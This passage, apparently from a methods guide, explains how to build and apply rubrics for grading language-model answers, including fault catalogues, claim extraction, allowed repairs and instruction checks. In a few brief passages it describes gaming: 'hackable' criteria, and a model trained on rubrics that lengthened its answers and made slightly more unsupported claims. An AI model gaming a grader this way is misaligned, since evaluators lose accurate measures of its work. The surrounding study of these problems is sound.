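Criteria can also depend on one another without overlapping. Qi and colleagues do not count "valid JSON" and "has the required keys" as redundant, since a file can be valid JSON (a structured data format) and lack the keys. The scoring rule determines how to add up dependent criteria.

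### Common faults in rubrics

Qi and colleagues built their catalogue from 85 rubrics, some by human experts and some by automatic methods. Three experts criticised each rubric and revised the list of faults over four rounds, until they found no new ones. The original version has eight faults, shown here with invented examples from a lease rubric:

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Relies on a term of judgement with no objective anchor | "Explains the notice rules clearly" |
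| Non-atomic | Combines requirements that deserve separate verdicts | "Gives the right fee in a bullet, with a citation" |
| Ungrounded | Requires a factual check but supplies no answer or method | "The total is correct" |
| Misaligned or rigid | Tests the wrong task, or is stricter than the request | "Recommends whether to leave" |
| Missing | Leaves a demand with no criterion | Nothing about the 100-word limit |
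| Hackable | Rewards an easily inflated proxy | "Cites at least ten clauses" |
| Low signal | Gives similar scores to answers of different quality | Only "mentions notice" and "mentions a fee" |
| Redundant | Scores the same requirement more than once | "Gives the 180-day period" and "states how much notice is due" |

The current version has nine. It drops low signal, separates misaligned from rigid, and adds miscalibrated weighting, in which minor criteria can make up for failing the main one. One of its tests is to calculate the score an answer keeps if it fails an essential requirement but meets all the others. An otherwise perfect lease answer with the wrong notice period would keep 9/10, which seems too high given that the error could make the tenant miss the deadline.

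A criterion that mixes content and form is non-atomic, and rubrics with this fault can still score well on some statistics. When Qi and colleagues merged criteria in expert-written rubrics, the average relevance of each criterion rose by about 1.5 standard deviations, because a merged criterion touches more of the task. Selecting rubrics for high average relevance therefore tends to favor merged criteria. Non-atomic criteria affected 26.3% of rubrics by human experts and 60.0% of automatic ones, but the experts' rubrics were more often misaligned or rigid (63.2% against 20.0%). Experts should therefore take particular care not to require their own preferred method or layout.

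Faulty criteria can make a judge less accurate than no criteria at all. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had model judges choose the better of two answers when the worse one was more polished. Low-quality rubrics lowered one judge's accuracy from 50.3% without a rubric to 39.6%, and another's from 61.0% to 49.3%. High-quality rubrics raised the judges' accuracy to 58.5% and 74.7%, respectively.

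In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) applied the eight-fault list to three medical benchmarks. On HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 physician-written criteria, GPT-5.4 flagged 65.4% of criteria as misaligned or rigid, 40.7% as subjective, 29.6% as non-atomic and 23.3% as ungrounded. It also found at least one missing criterion in 97.7% of the conversations.

These rates depend heavily on which model does the flagging. Across five models, the non-atomic rate ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, and the share of rubrics flagged as hackable from 1.6% to 41.9%. Kappa between pairs of models averaged only 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the fault, although the same models agreed well (0.74 to 0.88) on whether an answer met a criterion. A majority of the five models flagged 11.3% of criteria as non-atomic. The audit is reasonable evidence that physicians' rubrics contain faults, but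 poor evidence of how many. Writers can use a model to find criteria to recheck, but not to reliably count the faulty ones.

Dixit and Hosseini also tested whether combining several requirements in one criterion changes scores. They split criteria containing "at least one of the following" or "all of the following" into equally weighted parts with the same total points, then had the same judge regrade the same answers. An answer that meets one of four requirements earns full credit under "at least one" and a quarter after the split, so scores should fall. Under "all", the same answer earns nothing before the split and a quarter after it, so scores should rise.

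The scores moved as predicted. In the conversations with split criteria, splitting "at least one" bundles lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points, and splitting "all" bundles raised them by 18.9. In a comparison of six models on 512 shared conversations, splitting everything lowered scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points and left the ranking unchanged. On MentalHealthBench, splitting raised most models' scores slightly, because about half of the "at least one" bundles were penalties.

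The stable ranking is somewhat reassuring for benchmarks that average over hundreds of tasks, though models with closer scores could still swap ranks. It is less reassuring for someone comparing two answers to one task, as the lease example shows. Dixit and Hosseini recommend splitting bundled criteria into separate items, but acknowledge that "at least one" may be what the criterion's author meant. If any one of three documents would prove the tenant's identity, naming one is a complete answer, and splitting would penalise it for leaving out the other two. Criteria that require all the listed items are better candidates for splitting, provided that partial credit makes sense.

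### Checking that the task needs the document

Even an accurate, atomic content criterion doesn't test reading if the model already knows the answer. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a check for this in *Learning to Learn from Context*. They were generating training tasks from public documents, which models may have memorised, so they changed the names and numbers in each document and had a model write questions and rubrics for the new version.

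A strong model then answered each question twice, once with the document and once without it. In the second case they told it to answer from memory as best it could. A judge graded both answers against the rubric, giving a pass rate of *p*₊ with the document and *p*₋ without it. They kept a task only if

*p*₊ ≥ 0.60, *p*₋ ≤ 0.30 and *p*₊ − *p*₋ ≥ 0.40.

The minimum for *p*₊ removes tasks that the model cannot answer even with the document, perhaps because the rubric is wrong. The maximum for *p*₋ removes tasks that it can largely answer from memory. The required gap tightens these limits for borderline tasks. A task with *p*₊ = 0.60 needs *p*₋ of at most 0.20, and one with *p*₋ = 0.30 needs *p*₊ of at least 0.70.

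Of the generated tasks, 32.5% failed the check at first. Wu and colleagues tested the check by training one model on 3,000 tasks that had passed and another on 3,000 unfiltered tasks. The first solved 19.17% of CL-bench and the second 17.75%. The difference favors the check but is not much larger than the sampling error on 1,899 tasks. The argument for the check depends more on its logic and on cases like that of a well-known technical standard, where a model answered questions perfectly without the document but scored almost zero once the names and numbers had changed.

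Models can often meet format criteria without the document, as Wu and colleagues expected. Suppose a model guesses all the lease terms wrong and cites no clauses, but replies in three short bullets and nothing else. It meets three of the ten criteria, so *p*₋ is 0.30 and the task barely qualifies. If the request also specified a formal tone and British spelling, the same guesses could score 5/12, or 0.42, and the task would fail the check even though none of its facts are guessable. If a rubric has both kinds of criterion, *p*₋ should therefore be calculated from the content criteria alone, which here gives 0/6.

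Verdicts on single criteria can also help identify which ones test format. If a criterion tagged as content passes without the document, either the tag is wrong or the fact is too easy to guess. The verdict is a reason to recheck the criterion, but it doesn't settle which kind it is, because correctly tagged criteria can also give unexpected results. For example, the flag rule is an instruction but will fail without the manual, because no model could guess `Sequence_Gap_Warning`. The ban on unsupported claims is content but will pass if the model declines to guess, which is one reason to tell the model to answer anyway.

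### Three ways to structure content criteria

A plain list suits the lease task, which depends on a few facts. Longer answers may need more structure, which three benchmarks provide in different ways.

*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses one expert checklist for each type of task. All legal case summaries, for example, share a checklist of 26 items, such as the cause of action and the remedy sought. One model extracts the information in an answer relevant to each item, and another compares it with the same item from an expert's reference answer. Because extraction comes before comparison, the layout of the answer should have little effect on the verdict.

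The models in their test produced something for over 67% of the required items, but the best score for matching the reference was only 26.8% (an F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrong material). Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The gap is still a reason to avoid criteria such as "mentions the notice period", which Answer B would pass. A shared checklist is efficient for someone with hundreds of similar leases, but it takes considerable work to prepare. The one for legal summaries took experts over ten hours, and each document also needs a reference answer.

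*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about photographs, each with its own rubric. The rubric writer first describes the structure of a good answer, marking each part as a single fact, a strict list (every item required), a flexible list (enough items required), an ordered process or a relationship. Fixed rules then turn this description into simple checks for the judge. A flexible list of seven dishes becomes one check for naming at least two, plus a less important check for each dish. A process becomes one check for each step and another for the order.

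This gives a good answer to the problem of "at least one" bundles. The threshold stays whole, so an answer that names two dishes meets the main requirement, while extra dishes earn extra credit. Chen and colleagues also distinguish a missing fact from a contradicted one. Within each level of importance, the score is

*s* = (*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*),

where *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of checks that the answer meets, partly meets, misses and contradicts. Take the five facts in the lease rubric as equally important. Answer B meets three, omits the sum still to pay and contradicts the notice period, so it scores (3 − 2) / (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.17. If it had left out the notice period, it would have scored 3/5. That seems the right order, since a tenant who finds no notice period will probably look it up.

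GAMUT measures whether an answer contains the expected facts, so inventing a medical waiver doesn't lower the score if the waiver contradicts none of them. A rubric for a document task therefore still needs a criterion against unsupported claims. When Wu and colleagues trained a model to meet as many criteria as possible, its median answer length grew from 1,492 to 2,569 tokens, and it violated the criteria against invented claims slightly more often.

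Sharma and colleagues grade 101 tasks using 2,593 criteria, with weights from −5 to 5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5, whether positive or negative, are mandatory, and the rest are optional. This distinction helps explain a score such as 60%, which could reflect either a serious gap or a lack of polish. They also sort the criteria into six categories, including instruction following and use of references. The references category covers both whether citations are present and whether they support the claims, so it would need to be split before it could contribute to separate content and compliance scores.

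Each criterion should have a tag for importance, separate from its tags for kind and origin. In the lease task, the notice period is mandatory content, and using three bullets is a mandatory instruction if software has to read them. The 100-word limit may be optional even though the user stated it. Subtracting the deposit may also be optional if the company already knows what it paid.

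## Grading the content of an answer in the wrong form

Answer A states every fact in the lease rubric correctly, but in two paragraphs instead of the three bullets the company asked for. To give it a content score, a grader has to find the facts in those paragraphs. The grader may miss a correct fact because of its form, and this happens more often with a program that looks for each answer in a fixed place. A grader who tidies up the answer too generously may credit the model with facts it never gave.

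### Extracting the claims

The grader first saves the answer exactly as the model produced it, including stray symbols and any text outside the requested format. If someone later finds a fault in the grading rules, they can regrade the saved answers without running the models again.

The next step is to list the claims and final values in the answer, wherever they appear, without correcting them. The list for Answer B would include "notice period: 90 days" and "no fee if the tenant leaves for medical reasons". A language model can do this. It may need the questions (such as "What notice period does the answer give?"), but it should not see the correct values, because it might then report the expected figure instead of the one in the answer.

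A judge then compares the list with the content criteria, and with the lease to find unsupported claims, much as the FACTS Grounding judges check responses against their documents. Exact string matching is too strict for this step. In an example from *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models fill in data fields, the source gives a target age of "15 to 35 years" and the model wrote "25 to 35". Exact matching would correctly reject that answer, but it would also reject "15 to 35" for lacking the word "years".

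Finally, the grader records what it could not read and why. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a comparison of small models on mathematics, sorts responses into correct answers, wrong answers, extraction failures (text with no usable final answer) and hard failures such as crashes. Both kinds of failure count as incorrect, but the labels let a reader recalculate the score another way. Faults in the grading software need different treatment. In *Mellum 2*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model. They gave zero to responses that their checking software could not score, but retried the check if the software itself had failed.

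Such failures can matter even when they are rare. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of how reliably models answer, recorded 5,823 failed attempts by 18 models. Of these, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals, 2% were answers cut off at the output limit, and 0.1% were software faults. But the test's main score requires 16 successes in a row on a family of questions, so a single non-answer lowers the score for the whole family. The paper therefore also reports how much the scores would change if non-answers counted as correct.

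The extraction step needs its own check. For *LogicSkills* (2026), a logic benchmark, GPT-4o checked whether 100 extracted answers matched the original responses, regardless of whether the answers were correct. It flagged five, and a human reviewer found one clear error and one ambiguous case. In the clear error, the extractor kept an answer that the model had later revised. This is a good result, but with a sample of 100, the true error rate could still be around 5%.

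### Five kinds of malformed answer

Suppose the company had asked for the lease answer in JSON, with one field for each fact. The table shows how to grade the content of five kinds of malformed answer.

| Problem | Example | Content verdict | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong layout | Paragraphs instead of JSON | Grade every fact as usual | A format failure, which affects compliance only |
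| Invalid JSON with readable fields | `"notice_days": 180`, but no closing bracket | Grade the readable fields | A format failure, and how the grader read the fields |
| Missing field | No field for the sum still to pay | Look for the fact elsewhere in the answer; if it is absent, the criterion is not met | "Missing", as distinct from "wrong" |
| Truncated answer | The text stops at "still to pay: $40,0" | Grade the complete claims; the broken figure does not count | "Truncated", with the cause |
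| Two possible readings | "Notice: 90/180 days" | Not met, unless the answer says which period applies | "Ambiguous", with both readings |

*HYVE* (2026), a system for giving machine data to language models, instead uses a judge that gives the lowest of five scores to any output that isn't valid JSON, whatever values it contains. This makes sense if the next program would reject the output, but the result is not a content score.

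The cause of a truncated answer matters because the tester may have set the limit that cut it off. Kojic and colleagues found that some small reasoning models sometimes kept reasoning until they reached the token limit, and scored close to zero as a result. The researchers set a budget of 32,000 tokens, after which the model had to stop reasoning and answer.

Another option is to give the model an extra turn to state its final answer. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) did this in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, which studied whether models recover from a wrong answer earlier in the conversation. If a response hit the output limit or had no readable answer line, they allowed one more turn of up to 512 tokens. The model still supplies all the content, but it gets a second chance, so they also analysed the results without these responses. Models repeated a confidently stated wrong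 answer, despite having the right evidence, at a rate of 9.1% with or without them.

When an answer corrects itself, the grader should use the corrected value. For example, if it says "90 days" and later "the amendment changes this to 180", the grader should use 180. A JSON answer that contains `notice_days` twice, once with 90 and once with 180, is ambiguous, but many parsers (programs that read structured text) hide this by silently keeping only the last value. The grader can catch this by checking the raw text for repeated fields.

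### Which repairs are allowed

A repair is safe if someone who has seen neither the document nor the correct answer could make it, and if it leaves every stated fact unchanged.

| Allowed | Supplies content |
|---|---|
| Remove bold type or other markup | Remove a wrong item from a list |
| Add a missing closing bracket | Complete "$40,0" as "$40,000" |
| Rename `notice_period_days` as `notice_days` | Decide that an unlabelled "180" must be the notice period |
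| Treat "four months" and "4 months" as the same | Subtract the deposit when the answer does not |
| Match answers to questions by their labels | Shift unlabelled answers until they fit the answer key |

The same rules should apply to every model's answers, and the tester should fix them before looking at the scores.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) includes a prompt that is a useful template for such rules. The prompt instructs a language model to repair the JSON of a multiple-choice question while keeping the question, options and correct answer the same character for character, except where valid JSON requires a change, such as adding a backslash before a quotation mark.

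A valid file may still have lost some of its content. *RepairFormer* (2026), which presents a tool for repairing broken files, therefore measures validity and data loss separately. It calculates data loss as

data loss = *d* / max(1, *L*) × 100%,

where *d* is the number of single-character edits that separate the repaired file from the original valid one, and *L* is the length of the original. This works for comparing repair tools but is too forgiving for grading. Changing "180" to "90" takes two edits, which is less than 1% of a 300-character answer, yet it gets the deadline wrong. A grader should instead check that every figure and name is the same before and after the repair.

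Some repairs change both the form and the content of an answer. *GutenOCR* (2026), a system that reads text in document images, renames any field whose name contains "text" or "label" to a standard name before scoring. This changes only the form, as long as only one field matches. The system also moves coordinates outside the image to its edge, which changes the model's answer.

Whether a repair is appropriate also depends on its purpose. *HUGO-CS* (2026), which builds a dataset of cold-spray experiments from published articles, matched misnamed fields to the closest expected name in 36 articles. People relabelled 37 more articles by hand because the model's output was unreadable. Relabelling by hand is sensible when the goal is a correct dataset, but in grading it would replace the model's answer with a person's. Matching by similarity is also risky because similar names, such as `deposit_paid`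 and `deposit_due`, can mean different things.

Fallback rules can amount to guessing. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes a program that looks for the answer to a school mathematics problem in three standard formats and, if it finds none, takes the last standalone number. This suits problems with a single numerical answer at the end. In Answer B, the last-number rule would take 22.3, which is part of a clause reference. The program failed to find an answer in fewer than 0.1% of cases, but this says little about accuracy because the fallback rule accepts almost any number. The paper's figures for how often each rule led to a correct answer are more informative.

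### When a parser mistakes form for content

In a side experiment, Pagadala and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, 100 synthetic questions under several conditions, half of the time with a wrong answer planted in the conversation as a hint. Their parser marked 154 of 400 responses correct without the hint and 0 of 400 with it, so the hint seemed to lower accuracy by 38.5 percentage points.

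When they read the responses, they found that every rejected one contained the right answer followed by a source marker. The prompt had asked for the marker, but the parser had treated it as part of the answer. With the marker deleted, all 800 responses were correct. The hint had affected only how often the model added the marker, which made it look as if the hint affected accuracy. If the marker had been equally common in both conditions, both scores would have been too low, but the comparison between them would still have been valid.

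Some answers that fail to parse are correct, but in other cases there is no answer to grade. In the main search experiments, the agent Nemotron left 118 of 203 completed episodes without a readable answer. Of these, 92 were empty, and only 23 had an answer line that the parser rejected for being in bold. In the episodes where Nemotron had received the decisive passage, accepting bold lines raised the number of correct answers from 21 to 25 out of 51. Accepting them did not reverse the direction of any comparison. Nemotron's main problem was that it often kept searching until it ran out of turns.

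In another run, six of the 12 answers marked wrong had the right number followed by a unit, such as "115 students" where the key had "115". Counting these as correct would have raised the score from 24 to 30 out of 36. Pagadala and colleagues kept the strict scores and reported the correction separately, which was reasonable because an unblinded AI reviewer had found the six after the results were known.

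Parsing problems affect some models far more than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often text-matching rules failed to find an answer. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the rate was 12.3% for Apertus 70B and 1.3% for Gemma-3 27B. If failures count as wrong, Apertus's highest possible score is about 11 points lower than Gemma's, regardless of the content of its answers.

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), based on questions about Indian financial regulation, reports a larger effect. One DeepSeek model had 101 failures under strict scoring but only 8 after model judges reviewed the answers, which changed its rank. The judges have their own biases and may have been too lenient in some cases, but a drop this large suggests that strict scoring was mostly measuring format. Benchmarks can warn readers about this problem by publishing each model's extraction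 failure rate, as the science benchmark *ATLAS* (2025) does.

Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, tested models on new puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language. Their scoring program compared lists of answers by position, so one missing or shifted line could cost a model all the answers that followed. Many models also added item labels or otherwise strayed from the format. A light extraction script fixed most of these problems:

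| Model | Score before extraction | Score after extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.3 | 23.2 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 gained about 14 points without producing any new answers. Extraction also moved Gemini 3.6 Flash ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which mattered because only the top two frontier models went on to the olympiad's human jury. The jury gave Gemini a silver-medal score and never graded GPT-5.6 Sol.

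The jury gave Claude 79.5 and Gemini 60.5, closer to their scores after extraction than to their scores before it. This is only mild evidence that the script recovered real content, because the jury also graded explanations and gave harder problems more points. Sánchez and colleagues tuned the script on an older set of puzzles, which reduces the risk of fitting the rules to the test answers.

Extraction cannot help if the response contains no answer. Kojic and colleagues saw scores near zero on the question-answering part of RULER, a long-context test, because their model continued the prompt with more questions instead of answering. Zero is the right content score for those responses, but it is poor evidence that the model could not use the document, since the model behaved normally on RULER's retrieval tasks. To find out, the tester would need to change the prompt and run the questions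 again.

### Counting unreadable answers

In *WORTH Benchmark*, Zou and Xu (2026) gave models mystery stories with numbered sentences. The models had to select the key clues and the people involved in the killing, and reply in JSON. Only 47 of 70 responses fully followed the format. Zou and Xu graded the selections wherever they were legible, including in five of the six responses with invalid JSON, which gave them content scores for 67 responses. Rejecting every response with a format error would have excluded 20 of those.

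They excluded the other three from the averages. Two of these were valid JSON but cited sentences that did not exist, such as sentence 207 of a 134-sentence story. That is a content error, like the invented medical waiver in Answer B. Giving no credit for the invented sentences and grading the rest would have been better. Only the third response, from Kimi K3, was unreadable.

Each model had only five attempts at a story, so excluding one removes a fifth of the evidence. The usual alternative is to score it as zero, but this benchmark deducts points for accusing the wrong people, and most responses to the second story scored below zero. Counting the exclusions as zero would change the averages as follows:

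| Model | Average with exclusions | Average with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Hy4 preview | −1.25 | −1.00 |
| Kimi K3 | −8.00 | −6.40 |

Scoring unreadable responses as zero would lower Gemini's score but raise Hy4's and Kimi's. Hy4 would then tie with Claude Opus 4.6, and Kimi with GLM-5.3. Kimi would score higher for an unreadable response than it typically did for a readable one.

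A content score that runs from 0 to 1 avoids this oddity, because zero is the lowest possible result. Suppose a model gives *n* answers, of which *u* are unreadable, and averages *m* on the rest. Its true average must lie between

*m*(*n* − *u*) / *n* and (*m*(*n* − *u*) + *u*) / *n*.

If 10 of 100 answers are unreadable and the other 90 average 0.80, the average for all 100 is between 0.72 and 0.82. An empty answer does not add to this uncertainty, because it clearly contains no facts.

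The choice of denominator can change a score substantially. Nemotron was right in 21 of the 26 cases (81%) where it had the decisive passage and gave a readable answer, but in only 41% of all 51 episodes. The 81% reflects the quality of the answers it gave, not how often a user could expect a right one, which is the 41%. Pagadala and colleagues recommend using all episodes as the denominator. That is the better choice for a headline score, with the number of unreadable answers and the average for the readable ones reported beside it.

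### Where form carries content

Extracting an answer's claims into an unordered list loses any information carried by their position, such as the order of steps in a procedure. The extractor should record that order as a separate claim, such as "close the valve before opening the tank." If the model was supposed to number the steps and did not, the order in which they appear is the best evidence of the intended order.

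In a table, too, the meaning of a figure depends on its heading, since $12,500 could be the monthly rent or the deposit. The extractor should therefore copy each cell with its row and column headings. If a row has too few cells, the grader may not know which column each figure belongs to. Units can sometimes settle this, since "180 days" cannot be a sum of money. If two readings remain, the grader should treat the cell as ambiguous rather than choose the reading that matches the lease.

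Length is harder to separate from content because a longer answer has room for more facts. Answer A has 130 words, and the limit was 100. Its last two facts, the $40,000 still to pay and the need to write to the landlord's agent, come after the hundredth word, so its content score is 6/6 for the whole answer and 4/6 for the first 100 words.

The score for the whole answer shows whether the model found the facts, and it is the better default if the user will read everything. The score within the limit matters more when something enforces the limit, such as a form that cuts off text after 100 words. Scoring within the limit also makes comparisons between models fairer, because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. When the two scores differ, the grader can report both, as in "6/6 overall, 4/6 within the limit".

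For the shorter score, a fact should count only if the answer states it completely before the cutoff. The ban on unsupported claims should still cover the whole answer, because otherwise a model could improve its score by putting them at the end.

The score within the limit does not predict what the model would have written if it had kept to that limit. A full answer to the lease question fits in fewer than 50 words, so the model behind Answer A might have included all the facts in a shorter reply. The only way to find out is to ask the model for a shorter reply and grade it as a new answer.

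When a limit exists to prevent guessing, only the score within the limit is meaningful. Zou and Xu allow at most 20 clues for the second story and deduct nothing for wrong ones. A model that ignored the limit could list all 134 sentences and find every clue.

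## Checking whether instructions were followed

A compliance check uses the saved original answer, without any of the repairs allowed when grading content, so JSON with a missing bracket fails.

### What code can check and what needs a judge

Code can check an instruction about the characters on the page, such as a word limit, a required phrase or the order of named headings. An instruction about meaning needs a judge, and some instructions need both code and a judge.

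| Instruction | Method | A way the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Use at most 100 words | Code | Two programs count words differently |
| Reply in JSON with a field called `notice_days` | Code | The program rejects valid JSON because the model put it in a code block |
| Use the headings "Notice" and "Cost", in that order | Code | The program misses a heading in bold |
| Cite a clause for each figure | Code lists the figures and a judge looks for the citations | The code misses "four months", which has no digits |
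| Explain each legal term where it first appears | Judge, with a list of the terms | The judge accepts a mention as an explanation |
| Use a friendly tone | Judge | Two judges disagree about what is friendly |

A check written in code gives the same result every time, so a bug penalises every answer written in a style it mishandles. A judge handles unexpected wording better but can miscount or apply a vague standard unevenly. The rubric writer can make the standard less vague by naming something observable. For example, "Addresses the tenant as 'you' and does not blame them" is easier to judge than "friendly".

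### Counting words and bullets in the lease answer

The lease request sets a limit of 100 words but doesn't define what counts as a word. The total can change depending on how contractions, sums of money and clause numbers are counted. The table applies three counting rules to Answer B. The second and third come from programs in *ExecRubrics*.

| Counting rule | "landlord's" | "$50,000" | "22.1" | Whole of Answer B |
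|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the text at spaces, ignoring bullet marks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 45 |
| Count each unbroken run of letters or digits | 2 | 2 | 2 | 51 |
| Count only strings that start with a letter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 39 |

Answer B passes under every rule, but a longer answer might not. With the same mix of words and figures, a 90-word answer would count as 102 words under the second rule and fail, while a 115-word answer would count as just under 100 under the third and pass.

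Splitting at spaces is the best choice here because word processors count words in much the same way, so the user could reproduce the result. The check counts every string between spaces that contains at least one letter or digit, and passes the answer if the total is 100 or less.

For the bullets, the program looks for lines that begin with a hyphen, an asterisk or "•", followed by a space and some text. It passes the answer if there are exactly three. A separate check fails any other line of text, unless it is an indented continuation of a bullet. The rubric writer should settle the borderline cases before reading any answers:

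| Borderline case | Ruling |
|---|---|
| The answer has 101 words | Fail, because the user said "at most 100" |
| Only the clause citations take the answer over 100 words | Fail, because the citations are part of the answer |
| A bullet has two smaller bullets indented beneath it | Count one bullet |
| The answer uses "1.", "2." and "3." | Fail if software has to find bullet marks; otherwise accept |
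| A line contains only a divider such as `* * *` | Count it as neither a bullet nor text |

The writer can then test the program on invented answers, including one of exactly 100 words and one of 101.

### From IFEval to executable rubrics

Using a program to check whether instructions were followed became common with IFEval, a benchmark introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Its 541 prompts contain 25 types of verifiable instruction, including word limits and an exact number of bullets. GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions, and followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts.

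Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that very few instructions are fully verifiable. If the user asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake", a simple text match will reject the same sentence in bold. They therefore report a second, "loose" score. The program tries every combination of removing asterisks, the first line and the last line, and passes the answer if any version complies.

Loose scoring ignores a harmless opening such as "Sure, here it is:", but it would be unsuitable for the lease task. An answer with four one-line bullets would pass the test for exactly three bullets, because the program could delete one. Answer A would pass the word limit if each of its two paragraphs were a single line, because deleting the longer one would leave at most 65 of the answer's 130 words. It is safer to permit specific variations for each instruction, such as ignoring bold type around a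 required phrase.

Both scores are still used, for example in *Jais 2* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred language models. Newer tests cover more kinds of instruction. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) evaluates models on IFBench, which uses programs to check 58 types of instruction, and on FollowBench, which uses a model judge for instructions that code cannot verify.

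*ExecRubrics* tries to replace the model judge with programs, even for questions of meaning. A language model turns each written criterion into a Python program, which can then score any number of answers. When picking the better of two answers, the best programs were right 91% of the time on arguments, compared with 76% for a model judge using the written criteria. On medical answers, the programs were right 53% of the time and the judge 52%, both close to guessing. The fastest set of programs ran about 192 times faster than the judge.

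Picking the better answer is weak evidence that each check works, because an error that affects both answers equally cancels out. The published code contains many such errors. One program that scores arguments searches for words that signal a premise or a conclusion, but it also matches them inside longer words, such as "as" in "lease" and "so" in "lessor". In Answer B, the word "reasons" (from "medical reasons") contains "as", "reason" and "so", so the program would count that one word as two premises, a logical link and a conclusion.

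Matching whole words would fix this fault but not others. The same program treats "may" as a sign of cautious wording and ignores capitals, so it also counts the month of May. A program for medical answers reports a contradiction if a text contains both "should" and "should not", so a single "should not" is enough to trigger it.

The medical program also has a function that checks whether an answer followed instructions. When the user asks for bullets, one bullet earns full marks, however many the user wanted. When the user asks for JSON, the program searches for a pattern of brackets and quotation marks instead of parsing the text. Code is suitable for checking both instructions, but these checks are too loose.

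Even a search for an exact string can give the wrong result. A log that reads "No `Sequence_Gap_Warning` needed" contains the required flag but gives no warning. The grader should check that the flag appears in the right field of the right entry.

### How well judges check instructions

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on 3,486 verdicts about whether a real model's answer met one criterion. The criteria, all written or checked by people, came from existing instruction-following benchmarks. On part of this set, the study compared judges given one criterion per call with judges given the whole checklist. It also compared verdicts given alone with verdicts that followed a written explanation.

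The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that were met and its accuracy on criteria that were not. A judge that guessed would score 50%.

| What the judge did | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, no explanation | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole checklist, with explanation | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One criterion at a time, no explanation | 69.0% | 75.5% |
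| One criterion at a time, with explanation | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Both models did better when they judged one criterion at a time, with or without an explanation. But the way Pan and colleagues built the test probably exaggerates the gain. They first had four models grade whole checklists and kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed, so the test contains only criteria that had already proved difficult to grade in that format. They then took the reference verdicts from models that judged these criteria one at a time. Two people checked a sample of 160 reference verdicts and agreed with 85% of them.

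A second experiment avoids this selection. Three judges graded the same model's answers on another benchmark. When they graded whole checklists without explanations, their scores ranged from 55% to 80%. When they graded one criterion at a time with explanations, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%. Closer agreement makes a published score depend less on the choice of judge, though it does not prove that the scores are more accurate.

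Grading each criterion separately takes one judge call per criterion. Checking instructions with code reduces the number of calls, and in the lease rubric only the citation instruction needs a judge. Pan and colleagues also suggest using rules to check format structure. Each of the four judges they analysed by type of criterion did worse on format structure than its own average for criteria about form.

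*ReFormBench* (Gao, Li et al., 2026) gives an example of a judge miscounting. An instruction asked for exactly one note in parentheses, and the answer contained "($18,000)" and "(75 minus 70)". One judge counted two notes and failed the answer, while the other counted one and passed it. The two judges disagreed on about 12% of 150,000 verdicts. Code can count parentheses reliably, but someone must first decide whether a bare sum of money is a "note".

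ReFormBench has 5,000 instructions, each with three format requirements. The grading prompt instructs the judge to score each requirement 0 or 1 separately, without deducting marks because another requirement failed or a fact is wrong. Under this rule, Answer B would keep its mark for using three bullets despite giving the wrong notice period. The judge still sees all three requirements in one call, so one verdict could influence another. The main measure still requires an answer to pass all three.

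Requirements can be harder to meet together than separately, even when each is scored on its own. Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B each set of three requirements both together in one request and one at a time in three requests. The model met all three an estimated 64.4% of the time in a single answer and 70.5% across separate answers. A low score for one requirement may therefore partly result from having to meet the others in the same answer.

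### Instructions buried in a long document

When an instruction appears only in the document, following it depends on reading and reasoning. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 65 office tasks in fictional companies. Each task gives an agent (a model that can use tools) a company's files, usually with access to its email and chat. The median request is 53 words long, and the rules are in a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Thresholds and the names of people with authority change from task to task, so memorising one handbook doesn't help with the next.

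Code checks all 824 criteria by examining the files, messages and calendar entries that exist when the agent stops, so an agent can't earn credit by saying that it followed the rules. Of the criteria, 592 require an outcome and 232 prohibit one.

In one task, the agent has to schedule exit interviews for departing employees. Three criteria check the three correct appointments, and another requires the calendar to contain exactly 286 events, the original 283 plus the three new ones. This catches an agent that adds a fourth interview. It would not catch one that also deletes an old event, because the total would still be 286. Comparing the old events one by one would catch the deletion.

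In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting did best of 30 model configurations, meeting every criterion in 36.2% of trials. Many failures were close. In the June results, allowing one failed criterion raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to about 46%. These scores reflect factual reasoning as well as compliance. To schedule an interview correctly, the agent has to work out who needs one and when they are free, so a factual mistake can look like a failure to follow instructions.

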